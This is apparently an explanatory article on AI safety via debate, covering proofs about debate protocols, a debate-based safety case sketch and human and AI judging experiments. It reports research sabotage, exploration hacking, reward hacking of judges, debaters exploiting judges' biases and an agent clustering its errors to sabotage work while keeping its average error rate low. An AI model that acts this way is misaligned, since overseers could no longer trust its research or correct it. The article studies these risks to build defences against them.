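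*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which Irving co-wrote, argued that the plan could fail even if the AI researcher does not sabotage its work, because people might not be able to check that work well enough. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks with no clear measure of success, such as judging whether a result on a small model will hold for a larger one. If the AI researcher makes systematic mistakes in these judgements and nobody notices, people could confidently approve a misaligned successor.

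A commenter on Leike's essay added that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model might all make the same one. Leike had suggested that models could replicate important results many times, but this helps little if every copy shares the error. Leike also acknowledged that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite devoting much of its scalable oversight research to them.

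The automated-researcher study doesn't settle the matter, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure. They cited Bowkis and colleagues and warned that their results might not extend to research that people find hard to supervise. Their test with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 came closer to Leike's plan, but the two models were nearly equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index.

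Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will need AI systems to review one another, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If so, Leike's AI researcher would need to be ready before then. The theorists are short of time too, because a safety case based on asymptotic guarantees was still far off. Christiano's organisation is working on theory, but Wiblin described that work as a backup plan in case today's methods completely fail.

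## What the proofs about debate show

Most of the theory in the institute's plan concerns debate. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers proved theorems about which questions a limited judge can settle by watching two AI systems argue. The early theorems covered a vast range of questions but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Later theorems assumed debaters more like real AI systems but covered a narrower range of questions.

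### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei published the first theorem, which relies on an analogy with games, in 2018. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant asks whether the operators can keep the pressure safe for the next 30 hours, whatever goes wrong. Each hour the operators choose one of ten actions, and then one of ten faults occurs, so there are 10⁶⁰ possible histories. In a debate, one system chooses the operators' actions and its opponent chooses the faults. Their 30 exchanges produce a single history, which the engineers can simulate. If the operators have a safe plan, the first system can win whatever faults its opponent chooses; otherwise, the opponent can always win.

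Questions of this kind belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The 2018 theorem covers all of PSPACE. The judge needs only polynomial time, but both debaters must be able to play perfectly.

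In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a rule called cross-examination that extends the result to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Nobody could read such a proof, so the judge needs another way to check that a debater is sticking to one. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate since. A lying debater must either fix every detail of the proof in advance, including the flaw, or risk contradicting itself.

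*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) uses a form of cross-examination to work out how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. In a circuit of a million logic gates, naming one gate takes about 20 bits. The judge reads those bits and three more, for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

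All three results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. To play the plant game perfectly, a system might have to search an astronomical number of histories. Barnes and Christiano never expected this of real debaters. They had hoped that a capable model's concepts would let it find its way through a huge argument without searching all of it, but came to think this "overly optimistic".

### A flaw that neither debater can find

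Computers can quickly test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, even when the number is too hard to factor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. The debater splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. Its opponent has run the test, so it knows that one of the two claims is false, but in practice it has to guess which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range and factor a 2,048-bit number in about a thousand steps.

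The honest debater has an argument too, a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, though it can't say where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and a critic who can't find the mistake it alleges.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that checking a proof is much easier than factoring. They were more worried about ordinary arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they described a general method for building one.

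Suppose the plant is unsafe and a debater wants to argue that it is safe. The debater picks a related statement that seems about 50% likely, such as "the relief valve opens in time". It then claims that the valve opens in time, and that if it does, the plant is safe. If the valve sticks, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition fails. If the valve opens in time, only the second claim is false. Exactly one claim is false in either case, and neither debater knows which. The debater can split each claim again the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false.

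If one of 100 subclaims is false and an honest critic has to guess which, the critic finds the flaw 1 time in 100. The liar wins the other 99 debates, so training would reward lying. If the false subclaim splits into 100 more, and the false one among those splits into 100 again, the critic's chance of reaching the flaw falls to one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is far smaller than NEXP. MA is close to NP, except that the checker may use random choices and only has to be right at least two times in three. They saw an exception for arguments that still hold despite a few flaws, and later work built on this idea.

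### Writing out every step

Another way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debater write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves that under this rule, when a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is.

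The theorems treat human judgement as a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say about a question, but they have no formula for human judgement to analyse. The results cover the versions of NP and MA in which checking a solution may involve many such questions. For a legal contract, for example, the AI system would have to justify every clause, while a human rater would look at only a few sentences.

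The black box also weakens a precedent that Irving later used, the PCP theorem, which lets a reader check a formal proof from a few random bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the theorem fails once the proof includes questions to a black box. A single system therefore can't use the theorem to convince a judge about matters of human judgement. Adding a second system that competes with the first makes efficient checking possible again.

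The drawback is that the assistant has to write out the full justification for its 400-page report, and its opponent has to read it, even if that justification has a million steps. In the original form of debate, the two systems could go straight to the disputed part and leave the rest unwritten.

### The prover and the estimator

In June 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which keeps the recursion but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. Their main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and fixed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published the corrected version in July 2026 as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

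The two debaters have different jobs. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator says how likely each claim is. The corrected game goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability was too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims, using a rule that both sides accept for combining the answers.
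3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these, combined by the rule, gives a "yes" or a "no" for the original claim.
4. If the draw differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount. The estimator's score is the reverse.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two debaters repeat the process on it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

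Consider the argument with 100 subclaims and one unknown flaw. The estimator is confident that the main claim is false, so it says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 99% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.01. In the remaining case it is false and the prover loses 0.99. Its average gain is

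0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover also scores zero on average if it says that a probability is too high. In the older game, the liar won because the critic couldn't find the flaw in its argument. In the new game, the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, and it knows no more than the estimator does about where the flaw is.

This works only if the estimator treats the subclaims jointly. If it gave each subclaim an independent 99% chance of being true, all 100 would be true in about 37% of draws, even though it had just rated the main claim almost certainly false. The prover could then say "too low" and collect the difference.

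Joint probabilities take a lot of computation, because 100 subclaims have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of answers. The theorem is therefore practical only when an argument is split into a small, fixed number of subclaims, and an argument with 100 would need more than one round.

### The main theorem

The theorem applies to questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time with the help of human judgement. It also requires that, for most questions, an honest prover can answer every subclaim that could come up and splits claims in a stable way, so that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause only limited errors in the main claim. The number ρ (rho) measures how much these errors can grow in one round.

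If d is the number of rounds of splitting, the theorem makes two statements:

- **Completeness:** on most questions, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any estimator, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward to at most the share of questions it answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small tolerance.

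With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover earns at least 1/256. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly earns at most 0.6/256 plus the tolerance, so it would earn more by being honest. The researchers used this to prove a result about the equilibrium when the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it. If the conditions hold often enough, the prover at equilibrium answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly.

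"Often enough" is a strict requirement. With ρ = 4, three rounds and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 95% of questions, provided that each of the two further conditions fails on at most one question in 25,600.

### Why an honest prover can win

An estimator might try to cheat an honest prover by giving a true claim a low probability. In the next round, it must either admit the inconsistency and accept a penalty, or misjudge the subclaims as well. Stability limits how much smaller its errors can get from one round to the next. If ρ is 4, an error of 0.8 in the main claim requires an error of at least 0.2 in some subclaim, and the honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error.

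The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. The paper writes this as a reward ratio r = 1/ρ, so that each round's stake is the previous one divided by r. With three rounds of splitting, an estimator that starts with an error of 0.8 and stays consistent for as long as it can faces these numbers:

| Stage | Stake | Estimator's smallest consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening estimate | 1/256 | 0.8 |
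| After one split | 1/64 | 0.2 |
| After two splits | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| After three splits | 1/4 | 0.0125 |
| Human judgement | 1 | None, because the judge exposes the error |

The estimator gains 0.8/256, or about 0.003, from the opening lie. It then loses 0.0125, four times as much, at the human judgement. If it gives up the lie earlier, it loses at least as much at that point. Its best strategy against an honest prover is therefore to be honest too.

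### Why lying gains almost nothing

A dishonest prover may produce subclaims that nobody can settle. The estimator can't be expected to know whether they are true, so the proof requires only a weaker condition called indistinguishability. Over many questions, no test built from the prover's abilities should distinguish the true answers from random draws based on the estimator's probabilities. A prover that can't tell them apart can't reliably identify which probabilities are too high or too low.

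The proof constructs such an estimator by online gradient descent, a method that corrects a guess slightly each time someone finds a fault in it. The estimator starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If a test shows that claims about pumps are true more often than the estimator predicts, the estimator raises its probabilities for those claims, and the search for faults resumes. A standard theorem limits the number of corrections needed before no test reveals a noticeable fault. The finished estimator is a short program that makes all the corrections in turn, using the prover's strategy along the way.

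But nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because choosing each correction requires comparing the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and isn't too large, but training would have to find it by other means. UK AISI suspected that the exponential-time step is unavoidable and asked outside researchers to prove this or find a way to avoid the step.

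"Not too large" is also relative. The estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 when claims are split into two and about a billion when they are split into ten. The researchers describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's because q stays fixed while the questions grow. For a company training real models, the difference between 64 and a billion could decide whether the method is affordable.

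### Chains and majorities

Suppose a safety argument is a chain of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the whole chain holds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An estimator could lower this to zero by assuming that exactly one step is wrong, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step would still be 99% likely to be right. A 1% error in each step then becomes a 100% error in the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

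Now suppose the argument follows the majority of 101 independent pieces of evidence. Even if each piece is right only 70% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a similar example that doesn't depend on independence. In it, two-thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing the majority would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. The estimator's average error on the favourable studies would therefore have to be at least 25%, and ρ is 4.

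The claim that no combination of switches is dangerous is false if there is even one exception. The assistant could look for an argument that a single exception wouldn't defeat, perhaps one based on physical tests, safety margins and the record of similar plants. Such evidence might justify saying that the plant is very probably safe, which is a weaker claim than the one the engineers asked about.

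The protocol is less useful when an honest prover has only unstable arguments, because the estimator can defeat a true claim by lowering many probabilities slightly, and the judge can't distinguish this from a fair objection to a false claim. But soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover still gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues added that developers could tell whether training had worked from the prover's average reward, which stays below a known threshold if training has failed.

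That check needs a well-trained estimator. The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but a poor one could let a lying prover reach the threshold. The paper therefore recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

### Disagreement over what the result achieved

When the 2025 version appeared, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments much. She had never doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. To her, the harder problem was accepting honest arguments that are long and fragile while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the original account. She also found the title misleading. The 2026 version kept it, although the abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

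One reply was that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that these arguments threatened only completeness, and should change their minds substantially. The researchers had also said from the start that they didn't know whether most questions have stable arguments. Both sides agreed that the protocol rejects the honest argument if it is a long chain, which is the point that matters most for the chemical plant.

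Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second was that someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to locate any flaw in it. In the prime number example, debaters have concepts for checking a proof about the test but none for working out which range contains a factor.

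Another commenter objected that stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a mathematical proof in which every step must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied that stability and compactness can partly make up for each other, since what matters is how quickly a debate reveals which side is dishonest. They also suggested that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

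Many real arguments mix the two kinds. UK AISI expected most computations to have at least one unstable point, such as the choice of how to interpret the question, where a mistake could invalidate everything that follows. The theorems for the 2025 version assumed that everyone knew where those points were, which UK AISI called unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It also warned that evidence may look independent when it isn't. Three simulations of the plant provide little more evidence than one if they all use readings from the same faulty gauge.

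Another objection was that the prover might hide a flaw from the estimator. The theorem rules this out by letting the estimator consult the prover's strategy, which is reasonable if both are copies of one model. In the discussion of the 2025 version, its defenders said the estimator should also see the prover's reasoning or context. They accepted that the guarantee would fail if the prover were a very different or much stronger model. A developer therefore can't rely on this theorem when using an older, weaker model as the estimator to supervise a new one.

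### A limit on every debate of this kind

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Three of its four authors had found and fixed the error in the 2025 theorem, and the fourth was Brown-Cohen. In their protocol, the first debater splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. The second debater either wins at once by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further.

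Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a false answer at least a quarter of the time. If the debater had instead said that 50 papers supported the claim, a single false answer could reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules treat such a narrow majority as too sensitive to errors.

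The second debater only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, which determines how often to pick each one. It doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and 300 runs have a more than 99% chance. By comparison, fully checking a three-level argument that splits into 99 parts at each level would mean checking 970,299 final claims.

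The guarantee is also stronger than before because it holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator theorem is about an average over many questions. A system could exploit an average-case guarantee by choosing where to make its rare errors, and a guarantee for each question removes that advantage. Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier, but they reported no experiments.

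They also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the judge and the second debater together need about ρ^d human judgements, or simulations of them, to find a flaw reliably. With three levels of 100-step chains, that is about a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open whether stability was necessary, and this proof shows that it largely is for debates of this form. The result supports Barnes's view that long, fragile arguments remain a problem, and shows that redesigning the rules of debate will not be enough to solve it.

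Li and colleagues mentioned two possible ways forward. A protocol might exploit the fact that a dishonest debater also has limited computing power. Or it might use the inner workings of human judgement rather than treat it as a black box, much as classical proof systems use the inner workings of ordinary computer programs. They thought the second implausible because it would more or less require reading the code that produces a person's judgement.

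### Winning the game and learning to play it

These theorems describe what good debaters would do, but explain little about how a system becomes one. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues made this criticism in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). They also doubted that a superhuman system's important advantage would be raw computing power. Even a very capable AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve a problem of this kind, but it probably succeeds because it has learned which cases occur in nature.

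Barnes and Christiano had made the related point that debate can check reasoning someone has written down, but has more trouble with knowledge that comes from experience. For example, a physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on many earlier problems, without being able to justify it step by step.

Lechner and colleagues modelled debate as a series of questions from which the debaters learn. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one the judge uses. After each debate they see the verdict, but never the correct answer. In some problems of this kind, debaters who try to beat each other can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperative debaters can choose arguments whose verdicts reveal the most about the judge's rule.

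Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in debate than in ordinary online learning, where a learner's error rate can approach the rate at which its feedback is wrong. Lechner and colleagues found debate problems in which a learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. If d were 20, for instance, 50 wrong verdicts could lead to about 1,000 mistakes.

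The researchers constructed these problems to show what can go wrong, but the problems don't show that training on real questions would fail in the same way.

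## From a proof to a trained system

A developer would need much more than a theorem about debate to trust a system trained this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the institute, 2025) sets out the rest of the argument as four claims: training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, errors are rare at that equilibrium, further training keeps errors rare once the system is in use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

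### An AI research agent inside a company

The sketch describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. The company runs two copies of the system. One is an "oracle", which suggests and designs experiments for researchers but can't run any code. The other is an agent that works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send the agent a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

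A typical job, such as finding a good rule for storing context in software that operates a computer, would take a person 5 to 15 days. The company keeps to technical questions and avoids value judgements because Buhl and colleagues expected people to be less biased when judging technical matters.

The sketch examines the danger of research sabotage most closely. The agent might fake data, design a misleading experiment or leave a bug in the code, which might lead the company to conclude wrongly that its next model is safe. To prevent this, the company uses debate to train the agent to give correct answers, which is what the sketch means by "honest".

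### Learning to play the game

For the claim about training to hold, there must be a pair of good debaters that real computers could run, training must have settled, and it must have settled on the right equilibrium. A proof can establish that such debaters exist. A developer can tell that training has settled when further training adds little reward.

Showing that training has found the right equilibrium is much harder. When one player commits to a strategy first and every move fits in a table, a computer can find the equilibrium in polynomial time. Debate in ordinary language has far too many possible moves for such a table. Buhl and colleagues also warned that a model may learn things from experience that would take an enormous tree of arguments to justify, which could make good play very slow to learn.

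They thought the most likely obstacle was exploration hacking, although they called this "mostly a hunch". If a critic never tries its best argument against a false safety report, its reward still levels off, which looks the same to the developer as successful training.

Buhl and colleagues therefore wanted an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. A developer could look for such evidence without having to define or detect a hidden motive. They suggested several methods:

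- Freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing well.
- Draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best. Their score gives a lower bound on what the trained debater should be able to achieve.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Search the model's weights for signs that a little extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.

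The freezing test has a weakness if both debaters are copies of one model, because the opponent may avoid the same arguments. Buhl and colleagues didn't yet know how to provide a reliable guarantee, and they expected that it would need new white-box methods.

Researchers have since built models that resist training, so that they can test remedies. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) used models with 14 billion parameters that were deliberately trained to do this. The models planned their resistance in written reasoning, so a monitor that read the text could catch them. A larger model might hide its plan better. Nobody yet knows which kinds of training would produce exploration hacking unintentionally.

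Training can also fail to reach the equilibrium when the model isn't resisting. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate on questions about long reading passages. The prover and estimator began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and more capable models judged the final subclaims. After up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover often split a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

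Guan and Hou blamed a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how language models learn, rather than the small scale of their experiment, but the limitations they list make that hard to accept. They used small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts, and the prover hardly changed during training, so their debaters never became good enough to test whether skilled play favours the truth. They also trained the estimator directly on the judging models' verdicts, whereas in the theorem the estimator competes with the prover for reward.

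### From winning answers to true ones

The second claim is that skilled debaters give mostly correct answers. Debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check, so nobody can test this claim directly on those questions. Buhl and colleagues instead compared debate with an imaginary procedure called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge, or a model of one, about the end of every branch. They then needed to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

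Theorems such as the prover-estimator result compare debate with M, but whether M finds the truth depends on how people argue and judge. For example, a dishonest debater could change the meaning of a term between branches. In a debate about the chemical plant, "the pressure limit" might mean the limit for the pipes in one branch and for the tank in another. A judge who saw only one branch would miss the switch. Cross-examination could expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

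Human judges also make mistakes. Random mistakes should average out over many debates. If a judge picks the wrong side in one debate out of ten at random, arguing for the right answer still earns more reward. Systematic mistakes are worse because a debater can learn to cause them. If judges are always impressed by technical language, for example, training will reward technical language whether or not the answer is right.

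Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggested trial debates on questions with known answers, better tools for judges, and rules that let debaters block questions people are likely to get wrong. AISI asked theorists to find a protocol that could do this without anyone knowing in advance where people make errors.

In practice, people couldn't judge every debate in a long training run, so a model would have to imitate their judgement. The model might do this badly, or misrepresent their judgement on purpose to help the system in training. A developer would therefore need evidence about how accurately the model imitates people, as well as evidence about the people themselves.

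### Debates before human judges

One of the earliest experiments involved no AI. In a March 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Irving recalled that Beth Barnes had hired people to debate one another in front of human judges. Some debaters learned to steer the argument into a confusing area, and the judge then sometimes chose the wrong answer. Theorists had not predicted this strategy, which became the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving said in the interview that the problem was still unsolved.

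*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on debate between 2022 and 2024 gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Short debates without full access to the text did not help, and when the debaters had no information advantage, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

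Irving doubted that even the favourable results tested the game properly. In one experiment, debaters quoted from a hidden story and software confirmed that the quotes were real. He said honest debaters still won when the researchers turned this check off. In a true equilibrium they should have had no advantage, because a liar could invent any quote. He suspected that the models were bad at plausible lies or somewhat inclined to tell the truth. The original proposal was for debates of dozens of rounds, but models up to early 2025 could manage only about two.

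Carro and colleagues ran a larger test with 507 people across five experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each question, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Each person chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement.

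| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Their starting score was low partly because the study was designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

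The weighted vote supports theorists' suggestion that a jury might make fewer exploitable mistakes than one judge. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

Two studies from 2025 concern judges who already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser slightly lowered it. After debate, people were right 70.1% of the time. Models told to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, which is better than most of the AI judges' results in Carro and colleagues' study.

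The other study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), tested simpler methods than debate. It gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Researchers in the imagined company could have the same problem, because they would know that their system was usually right.

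### Persuasion without new evidence

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested systematic error more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's later speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on information the judge had seen first. They sometimes rewrote the correct side's speeches and sometimes the incorrect side's.

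Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved 8.6% of verdicts towards the altered side, with a plausible range of 2.9% to 14.2%. If the two sides would otherwise have won equally often, the altered side would win about 59% of the time. Each technique seemed to help by 7 to 11 percentage points, but there were too few participants to confirm any one technique's effect.

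The experiment may overstate the effect because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges and swayed none in the other direction. It also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. A trained opponent would earn reward for doing both. But a trained debater would have thousands of chances to find better tricks than the four the researchers chose.

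Neither Liu and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues let debaters split a claim into subclaims and pursue one of them. Their results therefore concern how well people judge a short exchange, which is only one part of the protocol the theorems describe. AISI had listed a trial of prover-estimator debate, with people or current AI systems, among the experiments it wanted done.

### Training against a weaker judge

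Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained models to debate to find out whether this would stop a model from learning to fool the judge that scores it. One of the researchers, Jonah Brown-Cohen, had helped develop prover-estimator debate.

Their model solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model that didn't learn during training. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solution also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. If six of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers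 but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its gains. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

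(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The steadier accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because where nobody has the correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and it is time to stop. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a round in which the writer answered the critic made up for this.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words, and they thought that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" without a restriction like this. They reported that another group, which trained debaters on easier mathematics, also saw accuracy rise while the critic misled the judge with false objections.

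A word limit makes harder material more difficult to critique. A critic of the 400-page report on the chemical plant could point to a wrong number on one page in 150 words, but might not have room to explain how assumptions from six chapters conflict. Recursive debate could let the critic narrow the dispute over several rounds, but Kenton and colleagues did not test it.

The gap in ability between debater and judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but all four games worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. In the mathematics experiment, the judge started out slightly better at the problems than the model, but the model overtook it during training. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would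 happen with a very large gap.

### Training that continues in use

A system that behaves well in training may meet different questions in use, or may have been behaving well only because it was in training. The third claim in the sketch therefore relies on online training, in which the company keeps training the system while using it. Each action the agent takes becomes the subject of a debate, for example about whether it is the right next step. The company updates the model after every k actions.

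Buhl and colleagues used a result from learning theory to limit the damage in the meantime. Regret is how much more the system loses in total than one that had acted as intended throughout. Let L be the greatest loss one decision can cause and T the number of decisions. (The sketch uses ρ for L, but ρ has another meaning in the debate theorems.) If the training signal is perfect, regret grows no faster than a constant times L × k × √T. If the trained system still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of its decisions, the bound has a second term, L × ε′ × T.

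As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a bad decision wastes at most one hour of work, the company updates the model every 10 decisions, and the trained system still gets 1% of its decisions wrong. If the constant is 1, the limits are:

| Decisions | Loss while learning (hours) | Loss from remaining errors (hours) | Average per decision (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
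| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.011 |

The average loss from learning shrinks as the system makes more decisions, but the loss from the remaining errors stays at one hundredth of an hour per decision. Better debate protocols and better judges could reduce the second loss, but more online training under the same flawed judge would not.

A setting is low-stakes if L × k is small compared with everything at stake. In the illustration, the system can waste at most 10 hours between updates, a loss a company could easily absorb. If one decision could release a dangerous model, L would be enormous and the formula would offer no useful protection, since the company couldn't correct the system after its first serious mistake.

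Online training updates must also come often enough, reach every copy of the model, and continue even if the model tries to switch them off. Buhl and colleagues suggested that outsiders regularly check that the company is following its own procedure.

### Errors placed where they do most harm

The fourth claim is that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Much like the institute's control team, Buhl and colleagues treated the agent as a capable opponent that would use every mistake the judges couldn't catch to cause harm. They argued that sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent couldn't take that many in one run.

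Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. An average run then has one bad action. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million.

A capable agent might not spread its errors so evenly. The same rate allows 100 bad actions over 100 runs, so the agent could behave perfectly in 90 runs and take ten bad actions in each of the other ten. It would then sabotage ten papers without raising its average error rate.

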